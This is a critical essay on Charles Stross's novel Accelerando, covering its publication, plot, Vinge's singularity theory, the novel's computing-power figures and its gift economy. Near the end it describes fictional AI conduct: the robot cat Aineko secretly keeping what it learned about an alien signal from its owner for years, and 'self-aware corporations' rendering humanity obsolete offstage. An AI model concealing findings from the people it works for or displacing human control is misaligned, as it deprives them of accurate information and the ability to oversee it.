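# Charles Stross's Accelerando: the AI singularity told as the story of one family

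## The novel and the ideas it starts from

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* is a science fiction novel about a technological singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange for humans to predict. It follows one family through three generations and most of the twenty-first century. Manfred Macx lives in the last years before machines overtake people, his daughter Amber grows up as they do so, and her son Sirhan inherits a solar system that humans no longer run. Stross first published it as nine stories in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*. Ace published the novel in the United States on 5 July 2005, and Orbit published it in Britain that August. Stross also released it as a free e-book under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share the text with credit, but not sell or alter it.

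Locus (2006), the science fiction trade magazine, announced on 17 June 2006 that its readers had voted *Accelerando* the best science fiction novel of the year. The Hugo Awards' *2006 Hugo Awards* lists it among the five finalists for best novel, an award that went to Robert Charles Wilson's *Spin*. It was also shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke, John W. Campbell Memorial and British Science Fiction Association awards.

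### A programmer in the dot-com boom

Stross, a British writer born in 1964, described his early career in an online discussion, Jon Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003). He qualified as a pharmacist in 1987, found within a year that the work did not suit him, and took a one-year conversion degree in computer science. He then wrote technical documentation for about four years. When the web appeared, he moved to Scotland and worked for a series of start-ups. The last was the payments company Datacash, where he was the first programmer and stayed until two months after it floated on the stock market. He had already accepted another job when the dot-com bubble burst in early 2000, and that job disappeared before he could start it. From June of that year he made his living from writing, at first mostly journalism about Linux.

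Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009) reprints Stross's account of late 1998 and early 1999, during his hard years at Datacash. He spent much of that time fighting with the payment system of a French bank's subsidiary, whose servers could process a customer's card payment and then lose the acknowledgement if the line between London and Paris failed at the wrong moment. He wrote fiction at weekends to distract himself from the stress.

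"Lobsters", the first of the nine stories, came out of that life. In *From Dungeons to Singularity*, an interview from shortly before the novel appeared, Stross called the story an attempt to distil the weirdness of working on a development team at the height of the boom. He and his colleagues joked about "web years", five to the calendar year. The story seemed to need a sequel, and while writing it he began to ask what living through exponential change would feel like. By then, as he recalled in Locus' *Charles Stross* (2005), he had conceived a trilogy of trilogies, with three stories for each of three generations.

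Stross has given slightly different dates for the writing. In 2003 he listed "Lobsters" among the work he finished in 1998 and early 1999; in May 2026, posting as cstross on a programmers' forum, he dated it to 1998. He also said in 2003 that the first draft of the whole book had taken five years, which puts most of the work between 1998 and 2003, but in the interview before publication he gave 1999 to 2004 for the stories. "Lobsters" appeared in the June 2001 issue of *Asimov's*. The publication history in Stross's novel dates the last two stories, "Elector" and "Survivor", to October/November and December 2004, but reviews from the time show that each came out an issue earlier. Tangent Online's *Asimov's, September 2004* lists "Elector" in that month's contents, and Tangent Online places "Survivor" in the October/November issue.

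Of the original stories, "Lobsters" was nominated for the Hugo and the Nebula, and "Halo" and "Nightfall" were nominated for the Hugo. For the book, Stross cut repeated explanations and fixed some serious inconsistencies in the plot. He told Locus that the book differed from the magazine versions by about a tenth. The trade term for a novel assembled from published stories is a "fix-up", but Stross joked in 2003 that his American publisher was too allergic to the form to allow the label.

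### The family and the plot

Manfred Macx thinks up profitable ideas, gives them away, and lives on the gratitude of the people he has made rich. Pamela, his fiancée and then first wife, works for the American tax authorities, persuading entrepreneurs who have moved abroad to pay what they owe. Annette Dimarcos, whom Manfred meets when she is in marketing at the French rocket company Arianespace, becomes his second wife. Amber is the daughter of Manfred and Pamela, who froze her as an embryo during their divorce. Sadeq Khurasani, a Muslim imam and engineer, enters the story when Pamela asks him for a religious ruling against Amber. He and Amber later have a son, Sirhan. The household also includes Aineko, Manfred's robot cat, whose intelligence grows from story to story until it far exceeds the family's. Stross (2003), in the same *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* discussion, explained that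 he made the name by turning Aibo, Sony's robot dog, into an "AI cat".

The novel groups the stories into three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". The dates below are approximate.

| Story | Time | Leading character | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Lobsters" | 2010s | Manfred | Uploaded lobsters ask Manfred to help them escape from humans. He finds them work as the crew of a space factory. |
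| 2. "Troubadour" | Three years later | Manfred | Manfred outwits Pamela's divorce lawyers and begins a relationship with Annette. |
| 3. "Tourist" | About 2020 | Manfred | A mugger in Edinburgh steals the devices that hold Manfred's memories. Signals arrive from outside the solar system. |
| 4. "Halo" | 2030s | Amber | Amber, in her teens, escapes her mother by making herself the slave of a shell company, then founds her own state near Jupiter. |
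| 5. "Router" | Mid-century | Amber | Uploads of Amber and 62 others reach an alien communications device, the router, three light years away. |
| 6. "Nightfall" | Mid-century | Amber | Beyond the router the travellers fall captive in a vast computer whose builders have vanished. They escape with an alien company. |
| 7. "Curator" | Late in the century | Sirhan | The travellers come home to find humans living in Saturn's atmosphere and themselves bankrupt. |
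| 8. "Elector" | Late in the century | Amber and Sirhan | Amber campaigns to evacuate the solar system and loses the election. The lobsters offer passage to those who want to leave. |
| 9. "Survivor" | After the singularity, in a distant colony | Sirhan and Manfred | Aineko returns and asks for a copy of Manfred, which it will destroy in use. |

The later plot is hard to follow without knowing that people in the book can exist in more than one copy. Forking creates a second running copy of a mind, which then lives its own life. The Amber who travels to the router is a fork. Another Amber stays behind, marries Sadeq, has a son, Sirhan, and dies, so the traveller comes home to a grown son she has no memory of. In "Survivor", as the reviewer Jeremy Lyon summarises it, an adult Manfred waits in a colony's digital storage for the universe to become more interesting, while Sirhan and his wife Rita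 bring up a child cloned from Manfred who has none of his memories.

### Vinge's singularity

Stross credits the central idea to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

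Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than any human. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computers over the preceding decades.

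Vinge argued that technical progress will run away once minds cleverer than ours direct it. Such minds can produce still cleverer ones in less time than they themselves took to produce, and the step then repeats. He compared this with an earlier change of pace. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, because the world has to test each variation. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster, because they can run the test in their heads by asking "what if". A machine that ran such mental simulations faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us.

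Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. But Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He thought rapid invention alone would give people a glut of riches that they never properly absorbed. The statistician I. J. Good had come closer to Vinge's idea in the 1960s. He argued that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also surpass them at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

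Vinge also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-equivalent but run very fast, from "strongly superhuman" ones, which differ in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never reach a single human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years of dog time. He thought that most speculation focused on the weak sort but that the strong sort was the better guide to what would follow. In *Accelerando*, the strong sort corresponds to the Vile Offspring, the human characters' insulting name for the posthuman minds that take over the inner solar system.

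The theory was awkward for novelists. Vinge wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", since their most diligent extrapolations ended in something they could not know. Stross agreed that the subject was difficult. He said in *From Dungeons to Singularity* that it had scared other writers because it destroys traditional plots, as human thoughts come to matter to events about as much as barking dogs matter to air traffic control. He decided to carry his story through the singularity anyway, although by 2011 he was arguing that a singularity of this kind was unlikely.

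### Measuring change in computing power

Vinge's dates depended on when computers would match the brain, and for that he turned to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom the novel mentions repeatedly. According to Vinge, most participants at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, that is, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. If so, computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never come.

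The other forecaster behind the book is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) projected the trend in computing through the twenty-first century. A blog review, The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), traced the first few stories to Kurzweil's chapters on the corresponding decades. In Lebkowsky's discussion, Stross said he had stolen the novel's clock from Kurzweil, though he misremembered the title of Kurzweil's book. The clock is the computing power of the solar system in MIPS per kilogram, which Stross reports in short bulletins between scenes.

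MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, measures how many elementary operations a computer carries out. The novel's figure is the total MIPS of every thinking thing in the solar system divided by the solar system's mass. Rock and gas add mass but no computation, so the average is minute at the start. It rises when computers improve and when someone turns more rock into computers. Each tick of Stross's clock stands for a tenfold increase in this average. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, for example, it grows tenfold in about five years, which gives about twenty ticks in a century. If the doubling time shrinks, the ticks come closer together.

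The clock can run for a long time because the characters go beyond ordinary computers and make computronium, which is matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011), a review of the novel, molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) converts a substantial fraction of the solar system's mass from "dumb matter" into computronium. The ship that carries Amber to the router is a piece of computronium about as big as a drinks can, with 63 people running inside it.

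### Uploading, and the lobsters

Those passengers are uploads, minds copied from brains and run as software. The idea assumes that a mind is what a nervous system does, whatever the system is made of, so a computer that reproduced the activity closely enough would also have the mind. Vinge reported that participants at the 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological form, and he credited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle with widely respected arguments against machine minds.

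Stross introduces uploading with an animal much simpler than a human. Early in "Lobsters", Manfred learns through his glasses that researchers in San Diego are uploading lobsters, starting with the stomatogastric ganglion and going one neuron at a time. In principle, this works by recording how a cell responds to the signals it receives, writing a program that responds the same way, connecting it to the programs already written, and moving on to the next cell. The result is a complete description of the nervous system at one moment, which the novel calls a state vector. Whoever holds this file can copy, run or delete it.

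In Amsterdam, Manfred gets a phone call from a voice with a heavy Russian accent. The caller says it works for the KGB's internet arm and learned English by feeding *Sesame Street* and *Teletubbies* to a neural network. It wants to defect. Manfred suggests that it post its state vector on the file-sharing networks, where nobody could ever delete it. The caller refuses in alarm, "Am not open source!", because anyone who downloaded it could run it, and it does not want to lose its autonomy. Manfred hangs up and only later works out that he has been talking to uploaded California spiny lobsters. He places them with Bob Franklin, an investor who needs a crew for a factory that will build copies of itself from comet material. The deal sets a legal precedent for other minds in software.

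The ganglion is real, and neurophysiologists have studied it for decades. It is a knot of about thirty neurons that drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach, and it keeps producing its rhythms in a dish after removal from the animal. It is one of the few nervous circuits in which scientists can identify every cell. In experiments published in 1980, physiologists inactivated chosen neurons to find out which ones generate the rhythm of the pylorus, the rear part of the stomach. The procedure in the story is similar in spirit, since it also treats the circuit as a set of known parts with separate jobs.

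Later work on the same ganglion also shows why a wiring diagram would not be enough for an upload. In 1997 Thomas Cleland and Allen Selverston described how dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells release, changes how lobster neurons respond to glutamate, another chemical signal. The same cells and connections can therefore behave differently depending on the chemistry around them. A faithful copy would have to include that chemistry for every neuron, of which there are about thirty controlling a lobster's stomach and some 86 billion in a human brain.

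## How nine stories and one family carry a century of change

Stross covers the century by alternating scenes with short bulletins. The scenes follow the Macx family, usually for a few hours or days at a time. The bulletins, written like news summaries, bring the reader up to date on the whole solar system, and many open with a greeting such as "Welcome to the fourth decade". The first three stories are three to six years apart, and from "Halo" onwards the gaps widen to roughly a decade.

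Because the history is in the bulletins, the characters rarely have to explain it to each other, and Stross can move very fast. In "Router" he gives a nuclear war between India and Pakistan one sentence, in the same bulletin as dragons nesting in the Scottish Highlands and raccoons that program microwave ovens. He also changes how he addresses the reader, from "human" in "Troubadour" to "little tapeworm" in "Elector". He explains that a tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a human about a hundred billion, and that the minds of the inner solar system are as far beyond us as we are beyond the worm. The bulletins make enough sense on their own that Raymond Arnold, in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* (2025), could reprint them as a summary of the novel's future with most of the family taken out.

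### What the figures add up to

These bulletins supply the figures for the solar system's computing power per unit of mass, which the novel uses to mark the passage of time. "Troubadour" puts the planets' combined mass at 2×10²⁷ kilograms, or 2×10³⁰ grams. It sets the critical threshold, after which the singularity comes, at one MIPS per gram, or 2×10³⁰ MIPS in total.

On the day of that bulletin, the world gains 10²³ MIPS in newborns and another 10²³ MIPS in new microprocessors. Stross writes that machines will supply most of the new thinking power within ten months, and that the solar system will reach the threshold about ten years later. At a constant 10²³ MIPS a day, factories would need about 55,000 years to reach it, so the forecast depends on how fast output grows.

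Stross gives two growth rates. In "Halo", the number of processors doubles every 20 million seconds, or a little under eight months. If total output grows at that pace, it doubles nearly sixteen times in ten years, and the factories make a total of about 1.9×10³⁰ MIPS in that time, almost exactly the threshold. In "Tourist", the doubling time is fourteen months. At that pace, output doubles fewer than nine times in ten years, and the total is about 2.3×10²⁸ MIPS, nearly a hundred times too little.

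The "Tourist" rate, however, measures growth in the number of microprocessors, not improvements in them. If the number of chips doubles every fourteen months and the power of each chip doubles every seventeen, total power doubles every 20 million seconds, as in "Halo". Seventeen months is close to the eighteen that people often quote for Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, so the two bulletins can both be right.

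The faster rate also fits the family's calendar. At that rate, machines would overtake the combined power of all living brains between five and six years after "Troubadour", which is when "Tourist" takes place. According to the bulletin in "Tourist", most of the thinking power on the planet is now manufactured.

The table sets out the totals that Stross gives or implies, with the average worked out from the planets' mass.

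| Bulletin | Total computing power | Average per gram |
|---|---|---|
| "Troubadour" | About 10²⁸ MIPS, nearly all of it in human brains | About 0.005 MIPS |
| "Halo" | 10³³ MIPS | About 500 MIPS |
| "Router", first bulletin | About 2×10³³ MIPS | 1,000 MIPS |
| "Router", last bulletin | 10⁴² MIPS | About 5×10¹¹ MIPS |

Stross makes some arithmetic slips. In "Halo" he counts a thousand trillion processors, each a tenth as powerful as a brain, which makes 10³² MIPS, not the 10³³ he prints. He also writes that the average "exceeds one MIPS per gram", though it would be at least 50 with either total.

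The threshold has passed, but the event promised in "Troubadour" has not visibly happened. In "Halo", Stross describes the solar system as "still pretty dumb, but it's not dumb all over". In "Elector", he dates the story to one gigasecond, about 32 years, after the singularity, then adds that nobody is sure when it took place, or whether it did. Vinge had described a wall across the future, but Stross's characters live through the change a day at a time without encountering one.

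Growth in the table is also uneven. Between "Halo" and the start of "Router" the total only doubles, which would take eight months at the earlier rate. Stross attributes this to almost all the solar system's matter lying below the planets' crusts, out of reach until somebody takes the planets apart. By the last bulletin in "Router" the dismantling has begun, and shells of tiny computers around the sun hold about a thousandth of the planetary mass. The total has grown by a factor of 500 million, or 29 doublings. This would take eighteen years at the rate in "Halo", but the bulletins in "Router" all fall within one outward voyage of less than seven years.

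The computing power Stross assigns to a human brain looks much too high. If 45,000 babies represent 10²³ MIPS, each brain is worth about 2×10¹⁸. In "Halo", nine billion people supply 10²⁸ MIPS, or about 10¹⁸ each. (Stross's birth rate is far too low, since the real world of the 2010s had more than 350,000 births a day, but correcting it lowers the first figure only to about 3×10¹⁷.) The Stone City traced the early stories to Kurzweil, but this number doesn't come from him, since he put the brain at 2×10¹⁰ MIPS. Moravec put it at 10⁸. In a 2020 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10⁹ MIPS was more likely than not enough to match what a brain can do, and that it was unlikely to take more than 10¹⁵, a thousandth of Stross's figure.

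Stross's figure is more reasonable as an estimate of the computing power needed for an upload, which has to reproduce one particular brain and not just match its abilities. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁶ MIPS for a detailed simulation of the brain's electrical activity and about 10¹⁹ for one that includes its metabolism. Stross's figure lies between the two. But his bulletins use it to compare the thinking power of people and machines, and the gradual handover in the early bulletins depends on the brain being very hard to match. Each new microprocessor in "Troubadour" has about 3×10¹⁵ MIPS, which equals three million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. By that measure, machines would have far surpassed humanity before Manfred reached Amsterdam.

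### A divorce, a runaway and a custody claim

The plot of "Troubadour" starts from Manfred and Pamela's future daughter, a four-day-old embryo frozen in liquid nitrogen. Pamela has adopted the views of Parents for Traditional Children, a movement that refuses to screen children for genetic errors that doctors could fix. Manfred cannot bear the idea that nature knows best, and he leaves after one row too many. They also disagree about money. Pamela wants to collect enough tax to keep the American government from collapsing, while Manfred does not believe in scarcity. Their marriage fails over whether to redesign the next generation and whether the old economy is worth saving, two questions that recur in the early bulletins.

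Pamela gets the child and keeps her genes unedited, but the result is the opposite of what she wanted. Most of Amber's friends in "Halo" have edited genomes. Amber makes up the difference with implants, and half of her thinking runs on processors outside her skull. Vinge had listed biological improvement and the merging of people with computers as separate routes to superhuman intelligence. By ruling out the first for her daughter, Pamela leads her to rely more on the second.

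"Tourist" is about falling behind. At the start of the book, Manfred lives "fifteen minutes into everyone else's future". Eight or nine years later, a teenage mugger called Jack steals his glasses, which hold his memories and run much of the software he thinks with. Jack puts them on, announces himself as Manfred Macx and tries to sell a church a business plan involving lobsters. Without the glasses, Manfred forgets why he came to Edinburgh and feels as if he had lost fifty IQ points.

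Annette recovers the glasses, but losing them has frightened Manfred. He is in his thirties, and that night he asks her how many types of processor are still in use thirty years after they were introduced. Annette already has brain implants, which he keeps putting off. His employer, the Italian politician Gianni Vittoria, reckons that half the people in Manfred's line of work now burn out within six months. Change has also overtaken Jack's mother, who lost her call-centre job when businesses stopped needing humans on the phone. The shelf-stacking work she found instead is disappearing too. Accelerating change now threatens to leave behind even Manfred, who was good at keeping up in "Lobsters".

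In "Halo" the gap is between parent and child. Amber speaks nine languages at six, only two of them human, and when she is seven her mother, Pamela, takes her to the school psychiatrist for it. Hoping to give her a normal American childhood, Pamela also moves her between schools and takes her to one church after another. Amber calls her father, Manfred, on a cardboard phone from a box of crackers and asks him to get her out. A court order keeps him away from her, but nobody thought to include Annette, who sends a parcel containing Aineko, a 3D printer and the papers of a company in Yemen.

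The company exists to own slaves, which Yemeni law in the novel allows. Once Amber signs herself over to it, the company becomes responsible for her instead of her mother. A trust fund controls the company, and Amber is the trust's main beneficiary, so the company follows her instructions even though it owns her. When she comes of age, she will control the whole structure and can dissolve the contract. The plan is for her to live with Manfred in Paris, but the cat talks her into joining a mining expedition to Jupiter, where no one can serve a writ on her.

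Pamela answers by attacking the contract. She converts to Shia Islam and claims that her daughter, as a minor, is now a Muslim too. The Yemeni code is reluctant to let anyone own a Muslim, and it makes Amber's welfare the concern of the local imam. This is Sadeq, who lives alone in a second-hand space station and is the only Islamic judge beyond Mars. Amber sees that each way out leads back to her mother:

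- If she renounces Islam, the contract ends, and American or European law returns her to Pamela.
- If she argues that a slavery contract signed in the United States was never valid, Pamela regains custody in the same way.
- If she accepts the imam's authority, she stays out of Pamela's custody, but Pamela may appoint her chaperone.

Amber escapes by founding her own jurisdiction. She lands on a small rock near Jupiter, draws electricity from the planet's magnetic field through long cables, and uses printers to make more printers. About seven months later she is queen of the Ring Imperium, a state that sells arbitration to other settlers. Sadeq listens to both sides and rules against Pamela because her motive is "polluted".

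This quarrel has consequences far outside the family. As sovereign, Amber can legalise experiments that other governments forbid, and she has the energy and raw material to carry them out. In the next bulletin, Stross calls her the first self-extending power centre in Jupiter orbit. Pamela's pursuit drives Amber to create her state, and that state's lasers launch the starship on which the middle of the novel depends. The pursuit therefore matters more to the plot than HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)* suggests, which treats it as a subplot and describes the book as going off at a tangent after its first three stories.

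The Stone City reads the characters as allegory, with Pamela standing for social and biological conservatism and Manfred for human innovation, and complains that the shallow writing leaves no room to explore the ideas. The labels suit the divorce but fit Pamela less well later on, when she appeals to tradition mostly to get her daughter back under her control. She also rewires Aineko's brain as a hobby, dislikes the churches as much as Amber does, and changes her religion to win a lawsuit.

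### The voyage of the *Field Circus*

Amber's starship, the *Field Circus*, is a one-kilogram computer attached to a hundred-kilogram light sail. Lasers near Jupiter push the sail. A ship big enough for a human body would need more energy than all the new states around Jupiter can supply, so the crew travel as uploads. The outward trip to the router takes nearly seven years.

Time passes differently on board for two reasons. The first is relativity, which slows the clocks of anything moving close to the speed of light, as measured from home. Late in the outward trip, Aineko remarks that two million seconds on the ship correspond to five or six million in the solar system, which implies a speed above nine-tenths that of light. The second reason, which matters far more, is that the ship simulates its passengers at ordinary human speed while the uploads at home run on ever faster machines. Stross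 writes that by the time the ship returns, the fastest minds at home will have experienced as much subjective time as will pass in the real universe before the last stars form, many billions of years from now.

The crew is therefore away when change is fastest. Stross sets a bulletin headed "Welcome to the moment of maximum change" while the ship is still outward bound. During the voyage, the inhabitants of the solar system dismantle Mercury, most people join the new forms of life, and computing power goes through those 29 doublings. Amber leaves in the fifth decade as one of the most advanced minds alive and returns in the eighth obsolete. The journey has taken away her place in the future, as the theft of his glasses took away her father's.

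Writers had met this difficulty before. Damien Broderick, a novelist and critic who wrote widely on the singularity, argued in a 2012 paper that if Vinge is right, no one can form reasoned expectations of what lies beyond it. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists some ways round the problem. A writer can show the effects on animals or on people whom the change has left out, or can skip the event altogether. Vinge skips it in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters sit out the singularity in suspended time and emerge to find humanity gone. Stross's travellers also miss the event, but bulletins keep the reader informed while they are away.

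According to the same entry, characters who keep their essential humanity watch the singularity in *Accelerando* from outside. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* calls the book science fiction's fullest attempt yet to depict what a singularity does to human life. The two judgements are compatible, since the novel has a great deal about how the change affects people and much less about how the new minds think or what they want.

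The voyage also produces the third generation's quarrel. In one bulletin Stross calls the travelling Amber the "relativistic twin" of the one who stayed near Jupiter, after the thought experiment in which one twin travels at high speed and comes home younger than the other. These twins were one person until the upload, and Sirhan is the son of the one who stayed. Manfred and Pamela fought over who should bring up their daughter, as divorcing couples often do, but Amber's estrangement from Sirhan could only happen in a world where people can be copied. In "Survivor", Sirhan brings up a child cloned from his own grandfather, reversing the order of the generations.

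Some readers think the copies weaken the story. Maria Farrell (2009), in *Why you should read Charles Stross*, compared them to the second half of *Wuthering Heights*, in which the original characters are dead or unrecognisable and "translucent copies" act out the same drama. She found this less emotionally satisfying, but thought it made readers feel the force of an old question, whether we are still the people we were before puberty or even a year ago. Following one family makes the question concrete. Because the returning Amber is still recognisably the girl who ran away from home, readers can judge how far she has drifted from the solar system's other inhabitants.

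### What happens offstage

A story about three generations needs change slow enough for people to grow up during it. In a talk in September 2005, two months after the novel appeared, Vinge (2005) distinguished "soft" from "hard" takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts for years, and people may dispute when it began and ended. A hard one might be over in less than a hundred hours and come without obvious warning. He listed *Accelerando* as an example of a soft takeoff, along with non-fiction books by Kurzweil and Moravec, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" as an example of a hard one.

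The slow-takeoff classification is fair, even for "Router", where computing power doubles every three months or less. But Stross first chose to write a family saga, which cannot fit into a hundred hours. The form requires a slow pace, so the novel is not evidence that a real takeoff would be slow.

Vinge saw reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but very few in a hard one. He favoured amplifying human intelligence because it might let researchers keep up with events as they neared the runaway stage and retain some thoughtful control over them. *Accelerando* is full of amplified people, including Manfred with his glasses and Amber with her implants, who each stay at the forefront for about a decade. They use the advantage to win lawsuits, make friends rich and reach the router, but neither tries to steer the takeoff as a whole.

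Governments do little to direct events either. They appear mostly as a nuisance or a joke, as when Amber, preparing to mine an airless moon of Jupiter, has to fill in an American form about endangered species near the site. The serious politics is about the rights of minds in software. In "Tourist", Gianni campaigns for a law that would let all of them vote and own property, but no one in the story proposes limiting how capable they may become. Farrell was unconvinced by the elections too, calling them "politics as we know it, with more processing power and faster cycles".

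The largest gap is in "Nightfall", where a bulletin announces that humanity has made itself obsolete. Stross gives the immediate cause as "an attack of self-aware corporations", but he does not show who wrote their software, what warnings people ignored, or whether anyone tried to stop them. Amber is three light years away at the time, a prisoner beyond the router. Because Stross keeps to the family, he can present the loss of human control as news from home.

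The novel also has no laboratory where people train these minds and check what they want. In one bulletin in "Tourist", the hard problem in artificial intelligence is getting software to feel embarrassment. The book comes closest to showing how a superhuman mind develops with the family's pet cat, Aineko, which began as a toy with a crude neural network. Manfred upgraded it for years, and Pamela secretly altered it so that it would break into his network of companies, but it never did. It also worked out what the second alien signal was and kept this from Manfred for years, partly because he treated it as a house pet. On the way to the router, it explains to Amber that it dislikes people who try to use it. She had not really believed it was conscious until a couple of years earlier.

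## Manfred's gift economy, software companies and legal rights for minds

Manfred Macx makes his living by inventing things and giving them away. In "Lobsters" he files patent applications, then signs the rights over to the Free Intellect Foundation, which lets anyone use the inventions without obligation. He tells other ideas to people who can build a business on them, and those who profit support him. A consumer protection group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, and a Scottish band has bought him a public transport pass. Six airlines let him fly as if he were on their staff, a tailor in the Philippines whom he has never met makes his clothes, and law firms handle his patents free of charge. When he tries to buy Pamela a present, the shop won't take his money because he once gave expert evidence in a lawsuit.

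Manfred gives everything away, but he files patents so that nobody else can own his ideas. For example, he has patented the use of genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select variations on a design, to patent every possible version of an invention at once. A company that owned this method could use it to close off whole fields of technology.

### Agalmics

Manfred is working towards what he calls "the agalmic future". The word "agalmic" comes from Robert Levin, who ran a chat network for free-software developers. Levin (1999), in *The Marginalization of Scarcity*, derived it from the Greek *agalma*, "a pleasing gift", and defined agalmics as "the study and practice of the allocation of non-scarce goods". Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, quotes a version of the definition that also includes the production of such goods.

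Levin reasoned that economists study how people divide up scarce things, while technology keeps making things cheaper. Anything cheap enough stops being an economic good, so someone needs to study how people share it. His model case was free software. A programmer who gives away source code still has it, and gains users who report faults. Levin called such giving "transfinite", because it hardly reduces the giver's supply, and positive-sum, because both sides can gain. He thought patents and copyright slowed the trend by limiting who may use an invention.

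Agalmics differs from barter, in which both parties give something up and agree on the terms first. It also differs from pure charity, since Levin expected givers to gain knowledge, satisfaction, recognition or indirect income. *Agalmics* (2002), a blog post by a reader who planned to put "Lobsters" first on a Hugo ballot, highlighted the idea that givers help themselves by helping others.

The novel also has a separate reputation currency. In "Troubadour", reputations trade on a public market, and Manfred's stands about thirty points above IBM's. He expects to spend ten points on an anonymous luggage service, and is alarmed to find he has lost twenty in two hours. Because spending points lowers his total, they are scarce, like money. Levin treated recognition only as one of the things a giver might gain, and proposed no unit for it. He also denied that agalmic communities are gift cultures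 as such, because traditional gift cultures depend on scarcity.

### Scarce rooms and scarce nurses

Everything Manfred gives away can be copied, but most of what he receives cannot, so only his half of the exchange is agalmic by Levin's definition. No other guest can use the suite in Amsterdam while he has it, and an hour that a lawyer spends on his patents is an hour less for a paying client. The consumer group had to raise the money for the hotel in the ordinary economy.

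In *Troubadour* (Stross, 2005), the politician Gianni Vittoria makes nearly this point. He likens Manfred to a medieval troubadour who has found favour with the aristocracy, and most other people to peasants who watch him in puzzlement. But a troubadour needs aristocrats, who need peasants, and if everyone in Amsterdam lived as Manfred does, nobody would clean the rooms.

Pamela makes the same objection with figures, telling Manfred that thirty million dollars would buy lifetime nursing-home care for a hundred pensioners. The American tax authorities want $12,362,916.51 from him, which is about what he would owe if he came home, founded a company and charged for his ideas. At her rate, that would pay for 41 people's care. Manfred replies that he works for everybody's benefit and that allocating resources will stop being a problem within a decade, but until then his free patents won't pay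 for nursing care.

A science fiction writer in Shareable, looking back on the hopes of those years, observed that open-source sharing had mostly been about "bits, not things", and that nobody was giving away tractors or hamburgers. The same sharing had made it easier for Google, Amazon, eBay and Facebook to gain monopoly power. Manfred's career follows that pattern, since he gives away ideas and the fortunes go to people with the capital to use them. He expects material scarcity to end, whereas Levin predicted only that it would become less common. Manfred's own way of life is poor evidence for his view, because it depends on other people's money.

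### A million companies with no staff

In "Lobsters", the firms left over from the break-up of Microsoft create subsidiaries and swap property among them so quickly that a tax demand arrives after its target has ceased to exist. Three years later, Manfred has a network of his own with more than 16,000 companies. It works like this:

1. Each company has three directors, all of them other companies, and is itself a director of three more. When a lawyer asks who owns one of them, Manfred names three others.
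2. Each company runs a script. Its directors send it instructions, which can include an order to pass instructions on.
3. Central software files the accounts and votes in new directors.
4. Some companies hold patents as capital and trade through ordinary online marketplaces. Others do nothing except direct.

Stross compares the companies to cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell follows simple rules about its neighbours and elaborate patterns result. With enough cells, such a grid can carry out any computation. Manfred's network is in effect a computer made of companies. Within days it grows to 1,048,575 of them, the total over twenty generations if the first is a single company and each company founds two more.

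Manfred built this computer to plan an economy. In the 1920s the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners would fail because, without market prices, they could not tell which use of steel or labour was worth most. Manfred says he can solve this "calculation problem". Inside the network, the companies allocate supplies as a Soviet planning office would. They trade with outsiders like any other firm, so a planned enclave can sit inside a market economy. Stross never gives the algorithm. By Mises's reasoning, the design could not replace the market everywhere, because the enclave takes its prices from the market around it.

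Gianni, a former professor of Marxist economics, accepts that the system would work but objects that a planned economy has to command people, who dislike coercion even when it serves their interests. Manfred replies that his system decides only where supplies go, not who must produce what. Gianni says that companies that need no humans are a good thing, but that if they direct what humans do, they enslave people to an abstract machine. Manfred answers that the market is an abstract machine too, "a lousy one". Gianni would rather wait. He expects growth above twenty percent a year, which would double the economy in under four years, and wants to take things out of the economy one by one until nobody pays for them, as nobody pays for air. His next candidate is processor time for uploaded minds.

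Marszalski regards the planning system as more of a thought exercise than a real alternative to the market. That is fair as economics, but in the plot the network has practical uses, which change over time. Pamela's divorce lawyer attacks it with an automated lawsuit every sixteen seconds, or about 5,400 a day. Some allege age discrimination by companies that have no employees. Manfred sells control of the network to a firm that the Italian Communist Party's pension trust owns through a shell company. He then uses the network to hold the rights to a huge stock of twentieth-century music, which pass from company to company every fifty milliseconds. Pamela gets his share of the profits but no control, and the companies let anyone who asks copy the music for free. Manfred tells Annette that the same arrangement could one day protect an AI or an upload from legal attack.

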